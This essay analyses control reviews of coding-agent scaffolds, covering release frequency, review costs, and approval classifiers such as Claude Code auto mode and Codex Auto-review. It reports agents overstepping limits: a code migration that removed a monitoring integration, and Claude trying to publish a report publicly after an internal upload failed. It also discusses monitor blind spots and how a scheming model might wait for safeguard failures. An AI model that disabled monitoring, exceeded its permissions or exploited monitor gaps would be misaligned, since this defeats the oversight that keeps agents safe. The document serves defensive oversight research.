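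The third change, made on April 16, added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold gives the model. The line told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line on April 20.

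InfoQ (2026) lists two weaknesses in the existing checks: staff were using different builds from the public, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. It also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The post-mortem does not confirm all of her claims. If a developer had set a control monitor to flag edits made without prior reading as suspicious, a shift like this would cause many more false alarms.

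Anthropic responded with these release checks:

- more of its staff will use the exact public build;
- every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further tests of what individual lines do;
- new tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit;
- its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code;
- any change that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout.

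The code reviewer may be a useful addition. When Anthropic reran it on the faulty edits with enough surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the context bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The case shows that a developer with a strong commercial reason to protect quality can test a one-line edit for weeks and still misjudge its effect. It is only indirect evidence about control, because Anthropic doesn't report that any of the edits weakened a safeguard or led to serious harm, and a forgetful agent may well be easier to contain.

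A weakened safeguard would probably be harder to notice. Anthropic credits its users' reports with helping it find and fix the problems, but users have little reason to complain when a monitor starts missing things, and may even like being interrupted less. Anthropic's extra caution applies to changes that might make Claude less intelligent, but a control reviewer would worry at least as much about an edit that made the agent far more capable.

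### How long a test result lasts

Safeguards can also change between reviews. OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent's code migration had removed a monitoring integration, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Any earlier verdict that relied on that monitor would no longer apply to the migrated program.

Even a deliberate improvement to a control can make it miss a few attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research attacked the classifier that decides which of Claude Code's actions may go ahead. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The update was clearly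 worth making, but a reviewer who reused the earlier passing results without retesting would have been wrong about that 2%.

One result in the same post may have been out of date by the time it was published. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired, compared Claude Code v2.1.205 with Codex v0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17. It tested them with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic published these figures on August 7 and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

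Three weeks is a short time to test two products and write up the findings, but Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week in the year to February 2026, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. At that rate, about 37 more would have appeared between the test date and the post. That count probably includes test builds, because only about 43 of the 288 Qwen Code releases in the same study were stable versions. Qwen Code still released roughly one and a half stable versions a week, and at that rate a three-week control review would be four or five versions out of date when it was finished.

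An old result still holds for the version tested after a new one ships. The new Auto-review may stop more attacks, fewer or the same number, and only another test could show which. The Claude Code result also applies only to the version tested, although the footnote's warning covers only an update to the competitor's product.

People also tend to leave out the details that limit a result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, reported Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 alongside the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. A company could make the same mistake with a passed control review if its records named the model but not the versions of the scaffold and monitors.

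### Why most releases may not matter

One objection to reviewing every release is that these are striking cases picked from thousands of routine ones. A Codex release contains about seven code changes on average, and many releases only fix a crash or adjust the display. It would make little sense for a red team to attack the whole system again after a release that only moved a menu.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds, one that made the model alternate between reasoning and acting and one that used several agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. That was within the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating the results as equivalent. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1%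 for the choice of benchmark.

The third scaffold, which used map-reduce, lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question among sub-agents and combines their answers. Gringras found that the splitting step usually left out the multiple-choice options, so the sub-agents were answering a different kind of question. The drop is therefore partly a measurement flaw, but the same fault could matter in real use. If a main agent's instructions forbid touching the live database, but the scaffold omits that rule when passing part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent may break it.

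The effect of a scaffold also varies between models, which the averages don't show. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the map-reduce scaffold, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold that proved harmless with one model will be safe to use with another. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration.

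These tests measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal in how models answer questions. None tested whether a safeguard could stop a hostile agent. The small average effects make it less likely that every new scaffold changes a model's general behavior, but they don't show whether broader permissions give a scheming model a way around the monitor.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the riskiest parts of Qwen Code to edit were those that manage context and communicate with the model, while changes to security features and the extension system were generally safe or neutral. That ranking concerns quality. For a control review it could be almost the reverse, which is another reason for caution about borrowing from quality research. An edit to the sandbox may have no effect on how many bugs the agent fixes and still let it reach a server that was previously blocked.

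### Sorting changes before a review

Developers who review only material changes must first sort edits by risk. The table rates some typical edits based on the evidence so far. The ratings are judgements, because no study has yet tested how well developers predict the result of a control review.

| Change | How it could alter the verdict | Can a developer tell beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, credential or wider permission | Gives the agent new ways to cause harm | The change is easy to spot, but its combined effect with existing access is hard to foresee |
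| Edit to a monitor, sandbox or log | Changes a safeguard that the review relied on | Usually, if the safeguards have their own files |
| New sub-agent | May move work out of a monitor's view or lose an instruction on the way | The change is easy to spot, but the gap is not |
| New memory or context handling | Can make the agent much more capable and change what monitors can read | Rarely without a test |
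| Reworded system prompt or new default setting | Can change how the agent behaves | Rarely without a test |
| Narrower permission | Usually lowers risk, though the agent may look for another route | Mostly |
| Menu layout, documentation or installer repair | Very unlikely to alter it, if nothing new reaches the model | Yes, by comparing what the model receives before and after |

The entry for narrower permissions is cautious because closing one route can push an agent towards a worse one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A developer who narrows permissions should therefore check which other routes are still open.

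Labels are a poor basis for deciding which scaffold changes need a new review. One edit to Qwen Code added support for other languages, which sounds cosmetic, but it changed the system prompt as well as the menus. That release used more than twice as many tokens per task as the one before. Another large edit in the same release may have caused some or all of the increase, but a reviewer who relied on the label would not have thought to check whether the language edit contributed.

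A developer could instead automatically compare three things in the old and new versions: the text and tools the model receives, the permissions in force, and the version of each safeguard. If all three are identical, the edit is unlikely to need a red team. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for related measures, including canary deployment, in which a small group of users gets the new version first, and safety invariants, which are conditions that must stay true after every edit. An invariant might require that every sub-agent's actions reach the monitor. A computer can check this at each release and block the release if the check fails, so nobody would have to judge whether the edit was material.

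Changes to prompts and memory are harder to assess, because the comparison shows that something has changed but not whether it matters. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict the effects of scaffold changes. GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited a coding agent's scaffold and predicted which of 89 tasks each round of edits would fix and which it would break. It correctly predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the new failures, and the latter figure is about twice what random guessing would achieve.

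The experiment also suggests why reviewing edits one at a time can mislead. When the researchers added the new memory, tools and control code separately, the gains totaled 11.1 percentage points. The complete scaffold, which also had a new system prompt, gained only 7.3 because several of the parts made the agent repeat the same checks. These were task failures in a single experiment with an AI editor. Human engineers and newer models may do better, but Anthropic's weeks of testing on one prompt line give little reason to expect people to predict the effects of their edits reliably.

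Whether the sorting is good enough depends on how likely the skipped releases are to open a gap. Suppose that 4 of 100 releases open a gap, and that the developer sends 30 to review, including 3 of those 4. The 70 skipped releases still contain one gap. In the earlier invented example, a review was worth doing once the chance of a gap exceeded 1 in 100, so at 1 in 70 even the skipped releases would be worth reviewing. If runtime checks would limit the damage enough to raise the threshold to 1 in 10, the developer could skip all 70 with some confidence.

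## Labour and compute, for one review and for one per release

In the summer of 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the safeguards around OpenAI's internal agents. At that rate, a developer would need about seven full-time reviewers to review a release every week, and 33 to review one every working day. Computing power would cost much less than the reviewers, provided the test tasks were short.

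### What outside reviews have taken

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to test the system that monitors the company's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and OpenAI received a 61-page report. Two people working for three weeks comes to six person-weeks of labour.

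That figure leaves out OpenAI's work. OpenAI employees accompanied both researchers on site, and its engineers had to patch the vulnerabilities the researchers found. If an employee had accompanied each researcher full-time, the total would be 12 person-weeks before counting the patching. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so a review that ended with a retest would have taken longer. Their public summary appeared on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended.

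Other reviews have taken less time on site. For one that METR published in March 2026, a single staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six.

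Apollo Research's two-week pilot on Claude Code is the closest of these to a scaffold review, because it tested auto mode, which is part of the scaffold. Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and ran a second round after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, so even a short review can include a retest. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives the team's size, so the pilot can't be converted into person-weeks.

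Apollo's next project is far larger. thezvi reports that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 104 person-weeks. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether hard tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A scaffold review would need to answer only some of these questions. The 104 person-weeks are still only planned. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo had not said when the work would begin.

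| Review | People | Length | Person-weeks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems |
| Apollo on Claude Code | Not stated | 2 weeks | Unknown | The auto mode classifier |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 | Monitoring of agents across the company |
| Investigation after the Hugging Face break-in | 3 | 6 days on site | About 4 on site | One incident |
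| Apollo at OpenAI (planned) | 6 | 4 months | About 104 | Training, tests, internal use and detection |

Six person-weeks is a reasonable figure for a worked example, but the figure for a real scaffold could be much higher or lower. The OpenAI pilot looked at monitoring across a whole company. It aimed to estimate how much agent activity the monitoring system covered and whether agents could get around it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. One coding agent is a smaller subject, and a team that had reviewed last week's version would not have to learn the system again. But a full control review would also have to test the sandbox and permissions and measure how much useful work the agent still completes.

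### The price of a test run

The most detailed public prices come from capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in total. The average run cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens.

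The $1.84 average covers models with very different prices. At the September 2025 prices used to calculate it, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer reviewing an agent built on a frontier model has no cheap models to lower the average, so $1.84 may be too low an estimate for that review.

A second estimate of the leaderboard's costs, $46,000, comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which took its cost data from the same leaderboard and attributes the higher total to runs added since. Because the data are shared, it does not quite confirm the first estimate, although Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites it as an independent reproduction. The paper also reports that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. That figure is more useful here because a developer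 testing a new release is in much the same position, with one agent and a fixed set of tasks.

The often-quoted $2,829 for a "run" on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, covers the whole benchmark. Hugging Face gives a range of $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and scaffold. Spending more did not reliably improve results. One agent solved 28.5% of the tasks for about $2,830, while another solved 57.6% for $1,686.

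The top price also leaves out prompt caching, a discount for text the provider has already processed. The discount matters a great deal for agents because they resend much of the same material to the model at every step. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of the leaderboard's coding tests and found that one agent's 50 tasks were listed at $489.29, 11.7 times the $41.76 they should have cost. Anyone budgeting from published prices should check whether they include the discount, although one faulty entry doesn't discredit the average.

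A scaffold change can also change the cost of testing the scaffold. Hugging Face reports that a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. The article attributes the spread to the scaffold, but if the configurations also used different models, some of it would come from the models' prices. Even a small part of that spread would matter to a developer, because a release that tripled the cost of running the agent would also triple the compute bill for its own review.

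More recent work suggests that a few dollars per run is still realistic for short tasks. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested robot-operating agents in more than 55,000 task runs between September and November 2026. Model fees came to over $120,000, or about $2.18 a run. The study also used more than 28,000 hours of specialised processor time. Adding that at Hugging Face's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour would bring the total to about $3.45 a run.

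Long tasks can cost much more. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, and each attempt with o1, an older OpenAI model, cost about $400. At that price, 5,000 attempts would cost $2 million. A control reviewer would most want to use long tasks to test agents that work for hours without supervision.

A control run would usually cost more than a benchmark run, because the developer also pays for monitors, red-team models and a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. On PaperBench, a judge based on a small model added $66 to each $400 attempt, or about a sixth.

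Reliable results also require repeated runs. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Safeguard tests need at least as much repetition, since a monitor that stops an attack once may miss it on the next attempt.

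### How often coding agents ship

At the weekly rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues found, Codex ships about 645 versions a year, probably including test builds. If about 15% of these were stable versions, as with Qwen Code, Codex would ship 96 stable versions a year, or nearly two a week.

Claude Code's release pace is harder to estimate. Anthropic lists v2.1.205 for mid-July, which by the usual numbering convention suggests around 200 small releases since v2.1.0. But developers sometimes skip numbers, and the version number alone doesn't show how much time those releases span.

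A weekly schedule is therefore a cautious assumption for a busy coding agent. A release every working day, or about 250 a year, is more than the estimate for stable Codex versions but well below the count that includes test builds. A company may also run those test builds internally, where a control review matters too.

### What a year of reviews would cost

Suppose each full review takes two people three weeks and uses 5,000 agent runs at $1.84 each. The runs cost $9,200. If a reviewer costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and works 46 weeks, the labour costs about $52,000. The $400,000 is an assumption, but compute would be the larger expense only if a reviewer cost less than about $71,000 a year.

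The table compares a tiered schedule with full reviews at two release rates. Under the tiered schedule, the developer ships every working day, puts each release through 500 automated runs, and carries out a full review four times a year.

| | Full review of weekly releases | Full review every working day | Tiered schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 52 | 250 | 250 |
| Full reviews a year | 52 | 250 | 4 |
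| Reviewers' time | 312 person-weeks | 1,500 person-weeks | 24 person-weeks |
| Full-time reviewers | 7 | 33 | About half of one |
| Cost of reviewers | $2.7 million | $13 million | $210,000 |
| Cost of agent runs | $480,000 | $2.3 million | $267,000 |
| Reviews under way at once | 3 | 15 | No more than 1 |

The agent runs in the tiered schedule cost $230,000 for the automated tests and $37,000 for the four full reviews. Altogether the schedule costs about $475,000 a year, roughly 3% of what a full review every working day would cost. These figures exclude the test environment and the developer's own support staff.

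The number of simultaneous reviews is the release rate multiplied by the length of a review. At five releases a week and three weeks per review, 15 reviews would run at once, each on a slightly different version. Much of the work would be duplicated. If one team found a gap that had been open for a month, the other 14 would probably be testing versions with the same gap. After the developer fixed it, their verdicts would all apply to versions without the fix.

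The reviews would also finish too late to gate releases unless each version waited three weeks to ship. The METR and Redwood pilot had a milder form of this problem. The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

### What the tiered schedule could miss

Five hundred runs will catch a common failure but may well miss a rare one. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each relevant attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

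*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 500 runs, and a 99% chance in 5,000. An agent in wide use may take thousands of actions a day, so even a failure this rare could happen soon after release. A scheming model might also recognise the situations in which the safeguard fails and wait for one.

Developers can't save much by running only selected test tasks. Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. It cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks the agents in nearly the same order. Similar methods cut the cost of question-answering tests by a factor of 100 to 200. But a control reviewer isn't trying to rank agents, and the method could discard a task because agents usually solve it, even if a safeguard fails on that task.

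According to CNA, the OpenAI pilot estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the company's internal traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. If an automated suite ran only on monitored traffic, every release could pass it without anyone learning that the rest existed, however often the suite ran. The researchers had set out to measure how much was covered, which is a different task from repeating known attacks.

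If the four full reviews are evenly spaced, a gap that the automated tests miss will stay open for an average of six and a half weeks before the next review starts, and perhaps three more before it finishes. About 62 releases ship between full reviews. The developer could shorten the wait by reserving some reviews for large changes. A submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, apparently OpenAI's, describes red-team assessments that may take place periodically or after changes to infrastructure or application code. Apollo Research expects to run its campaigns on monitors periodically, triggered by new monitor versions or rising model risk, and does not propose one for every agent release.

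Automated tests also create work for people. If 1% of the runs produce a result that someone has to check, and each check takes half an hour, then five checks per release add up to 625 hours over 250 releases. That is about 16 person-weeks, two-thirds as much as the four full reviews. If the tests produced more false alarms, they could easily need more labour than the full reviews. A developer under pressure might respond by raising the threshold for an alarm, which would save time but miss more attacks.

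The test suite can also be faulty. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent a significant amount on runs with one customer-service scaffold when they used a model to inspect the logs and found that data had leaked into the scaffold, making the results invalid. A similar leak in a control suite could make the safeguards look stronger than they are in every release reviewed with that suite.

### Whether time, people or money runs out first

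Calendar time is the first limit on reviewing every release before it ships. A three-week review can't finish before next week's version is ready. A larger team could shorten it, but six person-weeks of work would take at least six people to finish in a week, or 30 to finish in a day. The work wouldn't divide perfectly, so the real numbers would be higher, because each person would have to learn the system before they could usefully attack it.

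The next limit is probably the supply of skilled people. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. At the salary assumed above, that would pay for nearly 180 years of one reviewer's work, though METR has many other projects to fund. Even with that funding, specialists are hard to find. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that Apollo has three people in its San Francisco office and aims to have ten or more by the end of the year. Apollo plans to send six researchers to OpenAI, twice as many people as that office had in May, although it also has staff in Britain.

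Developers limit which outside evaluators they let in, so hiring more of them would not solve the whole problem. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams. An in-house red team avoids much of this difficulty and is easier to keep busy all year, but its members review their own colleagues' work.

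Money matters least to a large AI company running short tests. It would be the first constraint on a small firm that builds its own agent on another company's model, since seven reviewers might outnumber its engineers. It could also limit any developer whose agents work on long tasks. At PaperBench's $400 a run, even the 500 automated runs in the tiered schedule would cost $200,000 per release, or $50 million a year.

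### How far automation changes the answer

Automated tests largely solve the problem of calendar time for the checks they can perform. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines. They also cut the work of setting up a new benchmark, which could take a person-week, to hours. Once a control suite exists, its owner could run it in a similar way before each daily release.

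Models can also search for new failures. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes an automated search that varies a persona while keeping the task intact. On one benchmark, the runs on test cases kept out of the search took 2.4 hours and had a logged cost of $37, not including the search. Repeating those runs for 250 releases would cost about $9,300, roughly the price of the agent runs in a single full review, and each new search would add to that. However, the search looks for failures in ordinary tasks, such as a wrong answer to an unusual user, which are very different from deliberately evading a monitor.

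Automation has been less reliable at interpreting large amounts of evidence. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report, quoted in Mother Jones, says the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. That was in August 2026, and newer models may do better. But a control review assesses whether a capable model could deceive the people watching it, so reviewers have a particular reason to check another model's output.

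Some of the human work also recurs after each review. Apollo's second test of auto mode was informative because it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Once a developer has studied a set of attacks and strengthened its safeguards against them, passing the same set again is weaker evidence that they work, so people or strong models have to keep writing new attacks.

Partial automation would help a team that releases weekly much more than one that releases daily. If it cut a full review from six person-weeks to one, 52 weekly releases would need little more than one full-time reviewer, and two people sharing each review could finish it in half a week. A team that released every working day would still need between five and six reviewers, and all of them would have to work on each release together to finish it in a day.

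## Work lost to approvals, restricted permissions and monitoring

The cost of a control review ends when the reviewers deliver their verdict, but the safeguards they tested slow or block some of the agent's work for as long as it runs. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that little work is lost with their coding agents. When a second model took over approvals from the user, nearly all the interruptions disappeared, and in Anthropic's tests the second model also stopped more dangerous commands than people did. But both companies built these safeguards mainly for agents that make mistakes, overstep their instructions or are tricked. A safeguard against a scheming model would have to check much more of what the agent does.

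### What happened to 10,000 Codex actions

By default, Codex's sandbox limits edits to a chosen folder and switches off the network, and the user or Auto-review has to approve any action beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) follows 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

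Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times, so three interruptions is a 240-fold reduction, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". The company calls the count illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings. An agent that downloads software packages all day would cross the sandbox boundary more often than one that only edits code.

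The time lost to 720 interruptions depends on how quickly people answer. If each request waited two minutes for a reply, the agents would be idle for 24 hours. If each reply took ten seconds, users would spend two hours on approvals, many of them for routine requests such as fetching a web page. With Auto-review, the agents would wait six minutes for people to answer the three remaining questions, plus the time the second model takes to give its 720 verdicts.

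The count leaves out some of the work lost to the sandbox. An agent that knows it has no network access may never try the online search that would have solved its problem fastest, and the 10,000 actions don't include those that no agent attempted. The four safer routes may also have been slower, but OpenAI doesn't give their length. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A team that often adds tools will have to do that configuration often.

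A more complete measurement would run the same tasks with a safeguard on and off. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for automated approval in *Shall We Approve?*, using 682 programming tasks from a benchmark called SABER. Without an approver, their agent finished 57.4% of the tasks without doing harm. In the same scaffold, with each of five approvers that could block a command, it finished between 44.7% and 53.1%. The approvers reduced the share of tasks finished safely by between 4 and 13 percentage points, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance because each task ran only once.

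Ordinary work should lose less than that, because every SABER task contains a trap, such as a reasonable request whose obvious solution leaks a password. The approvers blocked at least one command in 37% to 79% of tasks. Harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% to between 6.7% and 18.8%, depending on the approver. The agent also declined or paused more often before any harm occurred. The total number of acceptable endings hardly changed if these safe refusals are included, but a developer who wanted the task done would still have to find another way to do it.

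### Longer runs and more pull requests

Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for more actions than Codex's does. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it needs the user's consent for most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a classifier makes those decisions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

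OpenAI counted requests for approval, while Anthropic measured working time between interruptions and doesn't define an interruption, so the figures don't show that Auto-review saves over 20 times as much as auto mode. If Anthropic also counts an interruption when Claude asks what the user meant or finishes the job, there is a limit to how much removing every permission prompt could lengthen the average run.

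A ninefold increase can still change what people use an agent for. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving him three pull requests, or proposed code changes, in the morning. With manual approval, a prompt at 10:15 p.m. that would have taken Zhou a few seconds to answer could have left the agent waiting all night, losing almost seven hours of work.

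Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. This is weaker evidence that auto mode causes the extra output, because users chose their own mode. People who already gave Claude long, well-defined tasks had the most reason to turn it on, and they would probably have produced more pull requests anyway. People who mostly work on delicate production systems might have kept manual approval and produced fewer. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of the work's value, since an agent can split the same work into more of them.

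Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 but left it optional for Enterprise customers at first. If output rose among users whose default changed, but not among similar users whose default stayed the same, auto mode would be a more likely cause, though a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

Some users return to manual approval when a mistake would be expensive. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Zhou does the same when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The ninefold average includes a lot of routine work, so it is a poor measure of the cost of approvals in sessions like these.

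### How often people catch a dangerous command

The case for taking approvals away from users rests largely on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor, and they believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even when a tester approved it.

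The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. If every prompt had gone to both, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the human check to the classifier would have accounted for only about half a percentage point of that, and it would have brought back every interruption. People might do better if they saw only a few prompts a day, since their decline over a session suggests that the number of prompts is part of the problem.

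There are several reasons to be careful with the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side stopped, and a checker that refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The experiment is therefore evidence about safety, and the work lost to needless blocks has to be estimated from other data.

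Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with reviewer fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which is weak evidence by itself because most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem willing to object when a prompt gives them something substantial to judge. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference could partly reflect which users chose each mode and which sessions were flagged.

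The human check stopped the agent and interrupted a person's other work, yet it still let through about six in seven dangerous commands. Replacing it with a classifier that answers in seconds and blocks most of those commands improves both safety and usefulness, but a developer can make that gain only once. Any further protection has to come from a stricter classifier, a slower model or wider coverage, and each of these makes the agent somewhat less useful.

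The gain from auto mode also depends on how carefully people were reviewing actions before. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" in safety for someone who reviews every action carefully, and does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Switching would save attentive reviewers time but might let more harmful actions through.

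Blocking can also increase the amount of work an agent finishes without causing damage. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Their approver, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, shows a second model what changed, and undoes the command if that model rejects it. Safe completions rose from 17.6% without approval to 60.8% with Caper, because the agent received a reason for each block and could try another way. In one case, it copied the source files itself instead of using a deployment tool that would also have overwritten one of them.

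### Needless blocks on ordinary and ambiguous work

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Its classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Used alone, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. In the second stage, the same model reasons about each flagged action before deciding. This clears most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

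A needless block in auto mode usually leads to one retry. Claude receives the reason for the refusal and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the session falls back to manual approval. If an agent took 300 harmless actions and the classifier checked all of them, a needless-block rate of 0.4% would mean 1.2 needless blocks on average and about a 70% chance of at least one, which is a small loss for a task of that length.

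An independent test found a far higher rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts the researchers wrote for DevOps work (deploying and running software). Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which systems the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. Auto mode blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions that reached its classifier and missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones.

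The researchers attribute the gap to the workload and do not dispute Anthropic's figures. Most of an engineer's tool calls are easy to judge. Running the test suite is harmless, for example, and a classifier can easily avoid blocking calls like that. AmPermBench leaves out the easy calls and keeps the ones where the right answer depends on what the user meant. If someone asks an agent to clear out old test servers, deleting one server may be what they wanted and deleting another may be a disaster, even though the two commands look alike.

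Anthropic had found the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request doesn't mention. A benchmark made up of cases with ambiguous consent therefore tests auto mode where it is weakest.

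The table compares these results with two others. Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 booby-trapped tasks with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on the safe version's command was unnecessary. They ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so their figures may not match those for the product Anthropic ships. The OpenAI row is for Auto-review.

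| Test | Harmless material | Needless blocks | Dangerous material | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 0.4% | 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Sandbox requests that users had approved | 0.9% | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 safe twins | 3.9% | 102 tasks with a hidden harm | 62.7% ended in harm |
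| Ji and colleagues | Permitted actions in ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | Forbidden actions in ambiguous tasks | 70.3% |

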